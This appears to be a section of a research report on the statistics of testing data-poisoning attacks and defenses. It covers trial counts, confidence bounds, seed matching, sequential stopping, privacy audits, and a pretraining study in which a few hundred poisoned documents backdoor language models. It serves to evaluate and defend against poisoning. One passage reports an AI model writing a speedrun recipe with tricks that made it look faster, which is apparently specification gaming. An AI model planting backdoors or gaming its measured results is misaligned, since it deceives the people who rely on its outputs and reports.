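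Memory, like training time, can limit an attack. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), Hammoudeh and Lowd tested a defense that looks for targets by estimating how strongly each training example influenced a prediction. Their adaptive attack adds this estimated influence to the attacker's loss, as in the formula above. The extra calculation took so much memory that they had to cut the number of poisoned images from 50 to 40 and use only four surrogate models. As a result, the attack's success rate fell from 77.9% to 64.3% before the defense was applied.

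Running the ordinary attack with the same reduced settings made the comparison between the two versions fair. The adaptive version was only slightly harder to detect. The defense's score for finding the poisoned images fell from 0.73 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect. This finding applies to an attacker with the same memory limit, and one with better hardware might do more damage.

### Choosing the best of several variants

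Tuning can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose all ten variants truly succeed 20% of the time and the researcher trains five victims on each. A single variant reaches three or more successes with probability 5.8%, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is

$$
1-(1-0.058)^{10}\approx 45\%
$$

On average, the best of the ten scores 49%. If the researcher publishes that score, readers will believe the attack defeats the defense about half the time. Another group that repeats the experiment with ten runs has an 11% chance of seeing no successes, and might announce that the defense works.

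The remedy is to choose the variant on one set of seeds and targets and measure it on a fresh set. The targets must be new because a variant may happen to suit the ones used for tuning. Only the fresh runs count towards the reported rate. If the chosen variant succeeded in three of five tuning runs and four of twenty fresh runs, the estimate is 20%, with a Wilson interval from 8% to 42%. Pooling all 25 runs would give 28%, which would include some of the luck that got this variant chosen.

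The same error favours the defense when its designers tune it on the seeds they report. Suppose a defense has no effect on an attack that succeeds half of the time, and its designers try ten settings with five victim runs each. By this report's calculation, there is an 87% chance that at least one setting will show no more than one success, which looks like a fall from 50% to 20% or less, and a 27% chance that at least one will show none. Here too, a fresh set of runs would almost certainly expose the mistake, provided the designers choose the setting before they look at the new results.

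If a researcher tunes a defense over many settings but tests it against one standard, untuned attack, both choices make the defense look better than it is, so the errors don't cancel out.

### A defense based on adversarial training

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tests a defense against a wide range of attacks, and some of its comparisons are reliable while others are fragile. The defense extends adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked inputs. The victim randomly splits each batch of training images into practice poisons and practice targets, runs a five-step poisoning attack on them, and trains the model on the altered images with their correct labels. The model gradually becomes less sensitive to the patterns that poisoning uses.

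The fragile comparison concerns Convex Polytope, an attack that surrounds the target with poisoned images in the network's internal representation. Geiping and colleagues report a success rate of 90.00% (±10.00) without the defense and 40.00% (±16.32) with it. Their general description gives 20 trials per experiment, but 20 trials would produce standard errors of 6.7 and 11.0 points. The published errors fit ten trials, with the variance divided by nine:

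$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{9}}=0.100,\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{9}}=0.163
$$

The attack therefore almost certainly succeeded in nine of ten trials without the defense and four of ten with it. Of the 77,520 ways to distribute the 13 successes among the 20 trials, 2,220 put at least nine in the undefended group. Doubling that fraction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.057 for Fisher's test, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

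The caption describes the defense as "significantly" reducing success. The word may mean only "considerably" there, but a reader could take it to mean that a test found the reduction statistically significant. Other methods give slightly different results. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from 8 to 75 percentage points, which excludes zero.

Geiping and colleagues also used a fixed list of seeds for all their experiments, so the trials can probably be matched. The undefended attack failed in only one trial. With these totals, the mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.031 if the attack also failed in that trial with the defense, and 0.070 if it succeeded. Only the first is significant. The defense probably does weaken this attack, but ten trials are too few to show by how much.

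Their other comparisons are much stronger. Five of them have yes-or-no outcomes and 20 trials per condition:

| Attack | What the victim trains | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, from an existing model | 75% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% |
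| Gradient matching, modified | Last layer only | 95% | 0% |

All five p-values are below one in a million, so chance can't explain these differences. For success rates of zero, Geiping and colleagues print "±5.59", which they chose because the usual formula gives an error of zero. The one-sided upper bound of 14% from 20 runs without a success is more informative.

It is harder to judge whether the attacks were strong enough. Geiping and colleagues did make most of them adaptive. For training from scratch, the attacker first trained a surrogate with the same defense and settings as the victim, then crafted the poison on that surrogate. When the victim started from an existing model, the attacker knew that model exactly. They also tried running the defense while optimizing the poison, but dropped this because it weakened the attack.

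The tests also had limits. Geiping and colleagues crafted each poison from a single starting point, mostly to save computation, whereas *Witches' Brew* had used eight for gradient matching. They believed that extra starting points help only a little, which may be true for undefended victims but not against a defense that makes good poison harder to find. MetaPoison's success fell from 64% to 11%, but they tested it with downloaded, ready-made poisoned datasets that were not adapted to the defense.

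Computing time explains some of these choices. One trial with training from scratch took about eight hours on a graphics processor, so measuring each success rate over 20 trials took about 160 hours. Comparing ten variants of the attack with five trials each would have added 400 hours to the work for one row of the table.

### What a convincing negative result needs

A failed attack is evidence that a defense works only if the same attack can succeed without it. The basic control is to train victims on the same poisoned data without the defense. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses this control to test an adaptive attack. The defense relies on models learning a backdoor faster than they learn ordinary images, so the attacker makes the poisoned examples slower to learn. The adapted backdoor still worked without the defense, with a trigger rate of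 99.99%. With the defense, the trigger rate was 0%.

That zero is measured on trained models. If it came from one victim run, the upper bound for a single failure means the backdoor could still take hold in up to 95% of runs. The control also can't show whether the model learned the poisoned examples more slowly. A researcher should measure the signal that the defense uses and report how much the attack changed it.

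When the defense changes the training method, the control can mislead, because poison fitted to a defended model may do badly on an ordinary one and still be the best choice against the defense. The researcher can then test the attack on weaker versions of the defense. Geiping and colleagues did this for Bullseye Polytope by changing the share of images used as practice poisons. As that share rose from 25% to 50% to 75%, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 70% to 10%. A broken attack would have failed at every setting, so the decline is good evidence that the defense lowered the success rate.

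Some attack success rates of zero follow from how the defense works. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method repeatedly removes suspicious examples and retrains until the model no longer gives the chosen target the attacker's label, so, as they point out, the defense is guaranteed to succeed on that target. Some of these successes could be due to chance. For one pair of classes, the adaptive attack succeeded in only 38.1% of runs without the defense, so a single retraining with a new seed would correct the error about 62% of the time even if the defense had removed no poison. Their retraining starts from the same initial weights, which may make this less likely. Training several new victim models on the cleaned data would show whether the correction holds in other runs.

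Evidence of tuning should include the failed attempts. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers on broken defenses usually show only the final attack, which doesn't teach later researchers how to find one. For a poisoning attack, the record should list the variants tried, the number of victim runs for each, the computing time, and whether adding crafting steps or starting points was still raising the success rate. If it was still rising when the budget ran out, the final rate is only a lower limit on the rate the attack can reach.

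The choice of targets also affects how strong the test is. Testing on the vulnerable inputs that Xu and colleagues advise defenders to protect first is more demanding and takes fewer runs. If the undefended attack succeeds almost every time, a few control runs are enough to show that it works, and any failures of the attack when the defense is on are easier to interpret.

A complete test of a defense against one family of attacks could look like this:

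| Purpose | Victim runs | Result and meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tune ten variants against the defense | 50 | Selects one variant, gives no reportable rate |
| Test that variant against the defense on fresh seeds and targets | 29 | No success: rate below 10% |
| Train on ten of the same poisoned datasets without the defense | 10 | Ten successes: rate above 74% |

The bounds are one-sided 95% bounds, and they apply to random targets if each of the 29 runs has its own randomly drawn target. The control runs reuse poisoned datasets from the main test, so the researcher doesn't have to craft new ones. The researcher can then report that the best of ten variants succeeded in none of 29 runs, which puts its success rate below 10%. The experiment does not support the stronger claim that the attack success rate is 0%.

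Even then, the result covers only the attacks that the researcher thought of. As Nasr and colleagues note, a test that fails to break a defense never proves that the defense is robust. The 89 runs in the table also assume a model that is cheap to train. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that researchers cannot run even the basic controls on large language models, since one training run can cost millions of dollars.

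### What a few successes can prove

Academic groups that can't meet these demands can still test defenses by trying to break them. The demands apply to claims that a defense works. Showing that it fails can take very little compute, because a successful attack doesn't have to be the best one, and it doesn't matter how the attacker found it.

Suppose a paper claims that a defense keeps the success rate at or below 5%. A critic trains five victim models, and the attack succeeds on three. If the claim were true, three or more successes would occur in about one in 860 experiments at most. The one-sided lower bound on the attack's success rate is 19%, so five runs are enough to reject the claim. Supporting the claim would have taken at least 59 runs with no successes.

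Suppose the critic tried ten variants and reported only the best. If every variant's true success rate is 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds in three or more of five runs is still only about 1%. If every true rate is 20%, the chance is 45%, as calculated above. Three successes in five runs can therefore refute a claim of 5% even after a search through ten variants, but refuting a claim of 20% requires a fresh set of runs.

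The critic also needs a control, but this one involves training a few victims on clean data with the defense in place, to rule out counting ordinary errors as attack successes. A model trained on clean data gives some targets the attacker's label, and a defense can make this more common by lowering the model's accuracy.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues' (2026) attack on language models survived 11 defenses that inspect or alter the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. *Phantom Transfer* therefore concludes that defenders should also examine the trained model. If a defense had stopped this attack, the result would have supported a much narrower conclusion, because a different attack might still have worked.

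## Getting more information from each training run

The plan above used 89 victim runs to show that a defense keeps one family of attacks below a 10% success rate. Experimenters can reduce the total compute by learning more from each run or by using less compute per run. Each technique for doing this relies on an assumption that sometimes fails in poisoning experiments.

### Matching targets and seeds

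To compare results with and without a defense, an experimenter can use the same targets, poisoned datasets and seeds in both conditions, so that each undefended run has a defended partner. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ be the standard deviations of the outcomes in the two conditions, and $r$ the correlation between partners. Over $n$ pairs, the difference between the two average outcomes has variance

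$$
\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_1-\hat p_0)=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2-2r\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}
$$

Without matching, the correlation $r$ is zero. If the standard deviations are equal, matching has the same effect as multiplying the number of runs by $1/(1-r)$, so a correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to doubling the number of runs. A negative correlation makes matching worse than using separate seeds.

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) trained a program to learn tax policy in a simulated economy, with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. Most correlations between runs that shared a seed exceeded 0.9. For the effect on wealth inequality, the matched analysis gave an interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as unmatched gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma's explanation is that each seed leads the program towards one of a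 few tax regimes, and adding the basic income rarely changes which one.

Networks trained from scratch probably don't behave this way, because training magnifies any difference the defense introduces. Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable, so matching seeds is more promising when the victim fine-tunes an existing model. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable.

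Matching targets doesn't depend on the two trainings staying similar. A bird photograph that is easy to attack without the defense will often be easier than average with it, whatever the seeds. Suppose there are $n$ targets with $m$ runs each per condition, and that both conditions have between-target variance $B$ and within-target variance $W$. Then

$$
\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_1-\hat p_0)=\frac{2}{n}\Big[B(1-r_t)+\frac{W(1-r_s)}{m}\Big]
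$$

where $r_t$ is the correlation between a target's true success rates in the two conditions, and $r_s$ is the correlation between runs that share a seed as well as a target. The airplane experiment gave estimates of 0.083 for $B$ and 0.084 for $W$. With one run per target, $r_t=0.8$ and $r_s=0$, matching targets cuts the variance by 40%, by this report's calculation. An experimenter would need 60 matched targets to get the precision of 100 unmatched ones. The saving shrinks if the defense stops nearly every attack, because the defended outcomes then hardly vary and there is little left to cancel.

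When both conditions use the same targets, differences in difficulty that affect both equally cancel out. *Memory or a Clock?* makes the same point about game maps shared by all the agents it compares. If the defense protects some targets better than others, that variation remains, and a claim about new targets has to allow for it.

Matching seeds takes no extra compute, so it is worth doing even when the benefit is doubtful. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends giving each source of randomness its own seed and reusing those seeds in both conditions. If a program draws all its random numbers from one stream, a defense with one extra random step will shift every later draw, and the two victim models will no longer see the data in the same order. Initial weights can't match when the defense changes the network's architecture. The analysis must also be paired,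 using McNemar's test for yes-or-no outcomes.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) used one fixed seed throughout to make its results reproducible. Its comparisons are matched, but each uses only one random draw, whereas a shared list of seeds would provide several. Repeating the experiment exactly would also reproduce any accident of that draw.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

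An experimenter who trains victims one after another can sometimes stop early. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, decides between two possible success rates by keeping a running score. Suppose the question is whether a defended attack succeeds 5% or 30% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way. Each run changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier its outcome is at 30% than at 5%:

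$$
\text{success: } \ln\frac{0.30}{0.05}=+1.79,\qquad \text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.70}{0.95}=-0.305
$$

The experimenter stops and chooses 30% when the score reaches $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.94$, and chooses 5% when it falls to −2.94. Ten failures in a row from the start give −3.05 and end the test. So do two successes in a row from the start, which give 3.58. The rule can be written as a table before the first run:

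| Successes so far | Choose 30% if reached by run | Choose 5% if still at this count after run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | – | 17 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 10 | 31 |
| 4 | 17 | 38 |

Wald's approximation gives an average of 13 runs if the true rate is 5% and 8 if it is 30%. It ignores that the last run usually carries the score past the boundary. An exact calculation for this report gives averages of 14 and 10 runs, with error risks of 2.9% and 4.5%. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 20 by the usual approximation and 24 by exact binomial probabilities.

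The test needs fewer runs on average, but it has no maximum length. It takes longest when the true rate lies between the two candidates. At a true rate of 15%, it takes about 20 runs on average and sometimes many more, and either result is wrong. The test also doesn't estimate the true rate. If it ends after two successes in two runs, that doesn't show that the attack always works, and an ordinary interval calculated from those two runs wouldn't account for the stopping rule. A claim about targets in general requires a newly drawn target for each run.

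Many experimenters use a less formal method, calculating an ordinary confidence interval after every few runs and stopping when it looks convincing. The stated 5% risk of error covers only one such check, and each additional check is another chance to be misled. Suppose an attack's true success rate against a defense is 20%, and the defense's designers hope to show that it is lower. After every run they calculate the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate, planning to stop once it falls below 20%. If the attack has never succeeded, they stop at run 14, and the probability of this is 4.4%. With one success they can stop at run 22, with two at run 30, and with three at run 37. By this report's calculation, the chance that they have stopped and falsely reported a rate below 20% reaches 9.8% by run 37 and keeps rising for as long as they continue.

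A confidence sequence solves this problem by giving an interval after each run, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. An ordinary interval's guarantee holds only for a single number of runs chosen in advance (*On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies*, 2022). Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build confidence sequences from imaginary bets. For each possible success rate, a gambler starts with one coin and bets on the outcomes of the runs, at odds that would be fair if that rate were the true one. If the odds are fair, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins, so the interval excludes every rate for which the gambler has reached 20.

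The freedom to stop at any time makes the intervals wider. If the gambler spreads the first coin evenly over all possible rates, the upper limit after $n$ failures and no successes is $1-(20(n+1))^{-1/n}$. That is 42% after ten runs, 26% after 20 and 7% after 100, compared with ordinary two-sided limits of 31%, 17% and 4%. Concentrating the bets on low rates would tighten these limits, provided the experimenter fixes the bets beforehand. The method works for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it also covers average trigger rates.

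### Recording how close each run came

A victim model that barely classifies the target bird image correctly and one that does so with high confidence both count as failed attacks. Without any extra training, the experimenter can also record the margin by which the attacker's label won or lost, or the adversarial loss.

If margins follow a bell curve, the success rate is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, as explained earlier, and the experimenter can estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the recorded margins. By this report's calculation, 64 margins then estimate a 50% success rate as precisely as 100 labels do, and 53 margins are enough for a 5% rate. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 50% takes 20 to 25 runs per condition with labels, but only about 11 with a t-test on margins, if the margins have the same spread in both conditions.

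The saving comes from assuming a shape for the curve, and that shape doesn't fit all-or-nothing backdoors like those in *SilentCall*. The assumption matters most when successes are rare. If ten runs all fail, with an average margin two standard deviations below zero, the estimated success rate is about 2%, whereas the labels alone are consistent with a rate of up to 26%. The lower figure depends entirely on the far end of the curve, which can't be checked with ten runs.

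An average loss can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Suppose the first attack gives the attacker's label a probability of 60% in nine runs, which all succeed, and fails in the tenth with a loss of 12. The second attack always gives that label 45% and the true label 55%, so it never succeeds. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the attacker's label, and lower is better for the attacker, so the second attack ranks higher with an average of 0.80, compared with 1.66 for the first.

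Defenses can also change the scale of the scores. A training method that makes a network less confident in general will shrink its margins even if every label stays the same. Margins are therefore safest for comparing variants of one attack on one kind of victim. The main claim should still be based on the labels, and the experimenter should choose the graded measure before the first run.

### Several targets in one model

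An experimenter can put the poison for ten targets into one dataset, train a single victim model on it and check all ten targets. This gives ten outcomes from one training run, though the experimenter still has to craft the poison for each target separately.

The ten outcomes share a seed, so they may succeed or fail together. The formula for repeated runs on one target also applies here, so $k$ targets whose outcomes have correlation $\kappa$ are worth $k/(1+(k-1)\kappa)$ independent runs. Ten targets are worth ten runs if $\kappa$ is zero, 5.3 if it is 0.1 and 1.8 if it is 0.5. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* found nearly independent errors on different images, which suggests $\kappa$ may be small, but those networks were trained on clean data. Estimating $\kappa$ for a poisoning attack requires training several models, so one training run isn't enough to work out how many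 independent runs its ten outcomes are worth.

Interference between the poisons is harder to deal with, because training more models doesn't average it out. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) planted several backdoors in one network that recognizes traffic signs. One backdoor's trigger was a single changed pixel. Its trigger rate was 1% when it was the only backdoor, but over 90% when it was planted with the others. Alex and colleagues suspect that another trigger, a small patch in the same corner, made the network more sensitive to that part of the image.

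Poisons can also weaken each other. In *Coward* (2025), planting a second backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network greatly reduced the trigger rate of the first when the two had different target labels. Backdoors that shared a label tended to coexist. The experiments added the backdoors one after the other, which may cause more interference than training on both at once.

Putting several backdoors in one model is especially likely to distort tests of defenses. The six older defenses that Alex and colleagues tried on traffic signs left an average trigger rate of 49% when each model contained one backdoor (calculated here from their results) and 84% when it contained all of them. One reason is that some defenses look for a class that stands out from the others, and no class stands out when many are attacked. If ten targets each need 1% of the data, the attacks also poison 10% of the dataset, which is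 a different threat from the one the experimenter set out to measure.

For large language models, sharing a training run may be the only affordable option. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Together, the experiments altered 1.8% of the training data. One planted a trigger that makes the model repeat its prompt, and the attack worked, as it had in an earlier study that trained models specifically to test it. Before the full run, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained existing models further on the experiments' data and found negligible interactions between the experiments. The result is evidence that the attack can work alongside nine other experiments, but it doesn't show how often the attack would work with other seeds.

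An experimenter can do a similar check with small victim models by training some of them with each poison alone. The experimenter then puts several poisons in one model only if the success rates agree with those from the models trained on one poison.

### What privacy audits do with one training

Privacy researchers have already cut the number of training runs in an audit from thousands to one. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. A proof gives an upper bound on $\varepsilon$, and an audit estimates a lower bound by testing how well someone can tell from the model whether an example was in the training data.

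Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used data poisoning to audit differential privacy. They trained 500 small models on clean data and 500 on data with a few poisoned examples to choose a threshold on a graded score. Then they trained another 500 of each kind, counted how often the score passed the threshold, and calculated Clopper-Pearson bounds from the counts. Using separate models to choose the threshold prevented that choice from biasing the final count. Even if the threshold had perfectly separated the second set of models, the largest $\varepsilon$ they could have established with 99% confidence was 4.54.

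Their results also show how much the random seed can affect the lower limit. For a small network trained without privacy noise, the limit reached that maximum when every training run started from the same weights. With ordinary random initial weights, it was between 0.10 and 0.79, depending on another training setting.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many trainings with many examples. For each of $m$ test examples, called canaries, the auditor flips a fair coin to decide whether it goes into the training data. After one training, the auditor guesses the coin flips from the model and may skip doubtful cases. In the simplest form of differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most

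$$
\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}
$$

Steinke and colleagues proved that the number of correct guesses is then no more likely to exceed any given threshold than the number of heads from the same number of independent coins with this bias. For $\varepsilon=1$ the bias is 73%, so 81 correct guesses out of 100 would rule out $\varepsilon=1$ at 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, a single training run showed that $\varepsilon$ was at least 1.8, compared with a proven upper limit of 4.

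The proof needs the coin flips to be independent, which the auditor ensures. The canaries' effects on the model can depend on each other, because the privacy guarantee limits what the model can reveal about each canary even to someone who knows all the others. A poisoning experiment with several targets usually has no coin flips, because the experimenter includes every poison, and no guarantee that limits how one poison affects another's success. Interference can therefore push the measured success rate up or down, whereas in an audit it can weaken the lower limit but can't make it invalid.

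Later work found that interference limits even audits. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) calls it the key barrier. Its simplest example is an algorithm that takes a list of zeros and ones and reports only whether the number of ones is odd. Someone who knows every entry but one can work out the last, so the algorithm gives no privacy. But an auditor who has to guess all the coin flips from that single answer does no better than chance. *UniAud* (2025) notes that one-run audits lose power as the number of canaries grows. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) designs canaries that are easy to detect but affect each other little. These improved one-run audits, which generally still give weaker limits than audits with many training runs.

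Poisoning researchers can also choose at random which poisons to include in a training run. Suppose an experimenter crafts poisons for 20 targets, picks ten of the targets at random, and trains one victim model with only their poisons. If eight of the ten included targets get the attacker's label and none of the excluded ones do, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.0007 (calculated for this report). The test is valid despite the shared seed because, if the poisons had no effect, only the random draw would determine how the targets with the attacker's label split between the two groups. The excluded targets also control for ordinary errors. The result shows that the poisoning worked in this model, but measuring the success rate over other seeds, or for one poison on its own, still takes more training runs.

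### Cheaper victims

The time for one victim run on CIFAR-10 varies greatly. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports about 42 minutes for ResNet-110, a deep image classifier, on an A100 graphics processor. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) puts standard ResNet-18 training at five minutes and offers recipes that reach 94% accuracy in 3.29 seconds, 95% in 10.4 and 96% in 46.3. In July 2026, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (Fulcrum, 2026) reported 1.828 seconds, down from the previous record of 1.98, for a recipe that the AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote and that starts training on smaller images. Fulcrum removed several tricks that made the recipe look faster, such as preparing data before the clock started.

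Measuring a success rate near 50% to within five points takes 385 runs, which is 32 hours of training if each victim model takes five minutes, or 21 minutes with Jordan's fastest recipe. Faster training makes large samples practical for a single poisoned dataset, but it doesn't speed up crafting. If crafting takes six hours, as it did for Huang and colleagues, and training takes 3.29 seconds, the formula for the most efficient number of runs per target gives about 80. With ten targets and the variances estimated earlier, going from eight runs per target to 80 lowers the standard error only from 9.7 to 9.2 points.

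Jordan's recipe also changes several things that could affect poison:

- Training lasts 9.9 passes instead of the 200 that many poisoning papers use, so the network sees each poisoned image far fewer times.
- The network is small, with about two million parameters, and its first layer is calculated from the training images and then frozen.
- The training labels are softened, which changes the scale of margins and losses.
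- The final prediction averages six slightly shifted or mirrored copies of the test image, which might undo an attack that works only on the exact photograph. An experimenter can turn this off, at the price of about 0.8 points of accuracy.

Two kinds of victim may react differently to poison even if they are equally accurate on clean images. To check, the experimenter trains both kinds on the same poisoned datasets and compares the attack's success rate on each kind. With the variances and the target correlation of 0.8 used above, measuring the difference to within ten points takes about 77 datasets, with one victim of each kind trained on every dataset. The check is worth doing only if the fast victim will be used in many experiments.

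Fine-tuning also saves time. Han and colleagues train victims for 40 passes when they start from an existing network, and 200 when they train CIFAR-10 networks from scratch. But an attack can work differently depending on how much of the victim is trained. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) found that a victim that trains only its last layer shifts the boundary between classes until the target falls on the wrong side. When the whole network trains, the boundary hardly needs to move, because the network changes its internal representation and places the target among images of the wrong class. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) notes that poison made to resemble the target in one network's internal representation fails if the victim retrains the layers that produce that representation. A high success rate on fine-tuned victims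 may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on victims trained from scratch.

Testing on smaller models can also understate how well an attack works on larger ones. An experimenter who tested only the smaller of Lelle's two models would have concluded that five poisoned examples were harmless.

Victims that train quickly are most useful for tuning an attack, because they can rank its variants correctly even when they give the wrong success rate. Training 100 victims on each of ten variants takes about 55 minutes with the 3.29-second recipe, compared with 83 hours at five minutes per run. Before relying on the ranking, the experimenter should train standard victims on a strong and a weak variant to check whether the order holds. The final success rate should come from new runs on the kind of victim the claim is about.

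## When the model is too expensive to train many times

The compute needed to pretrain a language model grows roughly with its number of parameters times the amount of training text, and larger models are also trained on more text. If the text grows in proportion to the parameters, pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model once takes about as much compute as pretraining a 600-million-parameter model 470 times. Researchers can use smaller models to help tune an attack, but they have to train large models to find out whether it works on them. They can usually do only one to three of these large runs per condition.

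### Seventy-two pretraining runs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poison when the model and its dataset are larger. Their backdoor makes a language model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. The eight combinations of model and dataset, each with three amounts of poison, made 24 configurations. They trained each configuration with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

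Souly and colleagues tested how much the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, when it followed any of 300 test prompts. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack never succeeded. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

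The strength of the backdoor and when it appeared did vary across seeds and model sizes. Charts from Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, show average rises of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 to 500 for the other three after training with 250 documents. With 500 documents, all four models ended with average rises between about 355 and 460.

The shaded bands in these charts run from the lowest to the highest result among the three seeds, and they are much narrower than 95% intervals. If four runs differ only in their seeds, the fourth has a one-in-four chance of being the highest and the same chance of being the lowest, so it has only a 50% chance of falling within the range of the first three. Overlapping bands are therefore weak evidence that two model sizes respond equally strongly.

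### What agreement across sizes adds

If all three runs succeed, the success rate is above 37% with 95% confidence, and if all three fail, it is below 63%. With three runs per condition, the p-value at any single size can't be below 0.10. Combining results across sizes can lower it. If 250 documents always succeed and 100 always fail at two sizes, the combined p-value is 0.005. If the same happens in all eight combinations of model and dataset, the combined p-value is about one in 13 billion (both combined values were calculated for this report).

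Pooling also tightens the bounds. If all 24 runs with 250 documents succeeded, as the paper's wording implies, the average success rate over the eight combinations is at least 88%. None of the 24 runs with 100 documents succeeded, so the average rate there is at most 12%. These bounds don't require the eight rates to be equal, because unequal rates make 24 identical outcomes less likely than equal rates with the same average. But the bounds apply only to the average, so the rate for one combination with 250 documents could still be as low as 37%.

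Repeating the experiment at one model size would have given a precise success rate for that size but no evidence about the others. The nine 13-billion-parameter runs used as much compute as about 4,200 runs of the smallest model, but those smaller runs couldn't have tested whether larger datasets dilute the poison. If the number of poisoned documents needed grew in proportion to the dataset, and the smallest model needed at least 100, the largest would need more than 2,100. The attack's success with 250 documents at 13 billion parameters is strong evidence against proportional growth, even with only three runs.

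Seeds may also matter less in larger models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten seeds learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. If backdoors follow the same pattern, success with the smallest model makes success with the largest more believable. That is an assumption, since these models learned from unpoisoned text.

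Undetected failures are then most likely with the smallest model and 250 documents. Its backdoor appeared only after about 75% of training, compared with 45% to 60% for the larger models. If that timing varies between seeds, as it did for Baherwani and colleagues, some runs could end before the backdoor appears, and a sample of three seeds would often include no such run.

### How well the runs locate the threshold

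The pooled runs are strong evidence that the attack goes from rarely working to usually working between 100 and 250 documents. Souly and colleagues trained no models with 150 or 200 documents, so the runs don't show the success rate for any number in between. The transition could be narrow or span most of that range, and it could occur near 110 documents for one model and near 240 for another.

The number of documents needed could therefore still grow slowly with the dataset. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a 43-fold difference, and the tested amounts of poison could not reveal an increase of less than 2.5-fold across that range. By this report's calculation, the number needed could therefore rise by up to 18% with each doubling of the dataset. At that rate, it would roughly triple on a dataset a hundred times larger. "Near-constant" fairly describes the tested range,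 but extending it to much larger models requires more evidence.

Measurements taken during training narrow the gap somewhat. In the runs with 250 documents, the backdoor began to appear after roughly 110 documents for the 2-billion-parameter model, 140 to 150 for the two largest and 190 for the smallest (estimated here from Anthropic's charts). These counts don't suggest that larger models need more poison. In the runs with 500 documents, the two largest models began to respond after 100 to 125, so a total of 100 may have been only slightly too few for them.

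These measurements are weaker evidence than separate runs would be. Checkpoints from one run share its seed, and a model that has trained on 125 poisoned documents by the halfway point differs from one that has trained on 125 by the end.

Near the threshold at which a model learns a behavior, a few runs could easily give a misleading result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues continued training existing language models on mixes of news text and multiple-choice questions. They simulated 80 seeds for each mix by randomly resetting the models' final attention and output layers before the additional training. When questions made up 10% of the data, the half-billion-parameter models split into a group that could answer in the required format and a group that couldn't. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 models could. A study with one run at each percentage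 might have placed the threshold at either end of that range.

The same technique might show how much a backdoor depends on the seed, although a partial reset may produce less variation than a new pretraining run. A sweep with small models would be more direct. Training 100 models with 600 million parameters at each of ten amounts between 100 and 250 poisoned documents would take about as much compute as two 13-billion-parameter runs. The large runs could then show whether the curve holds at other sizes.

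### Noise in other training settings

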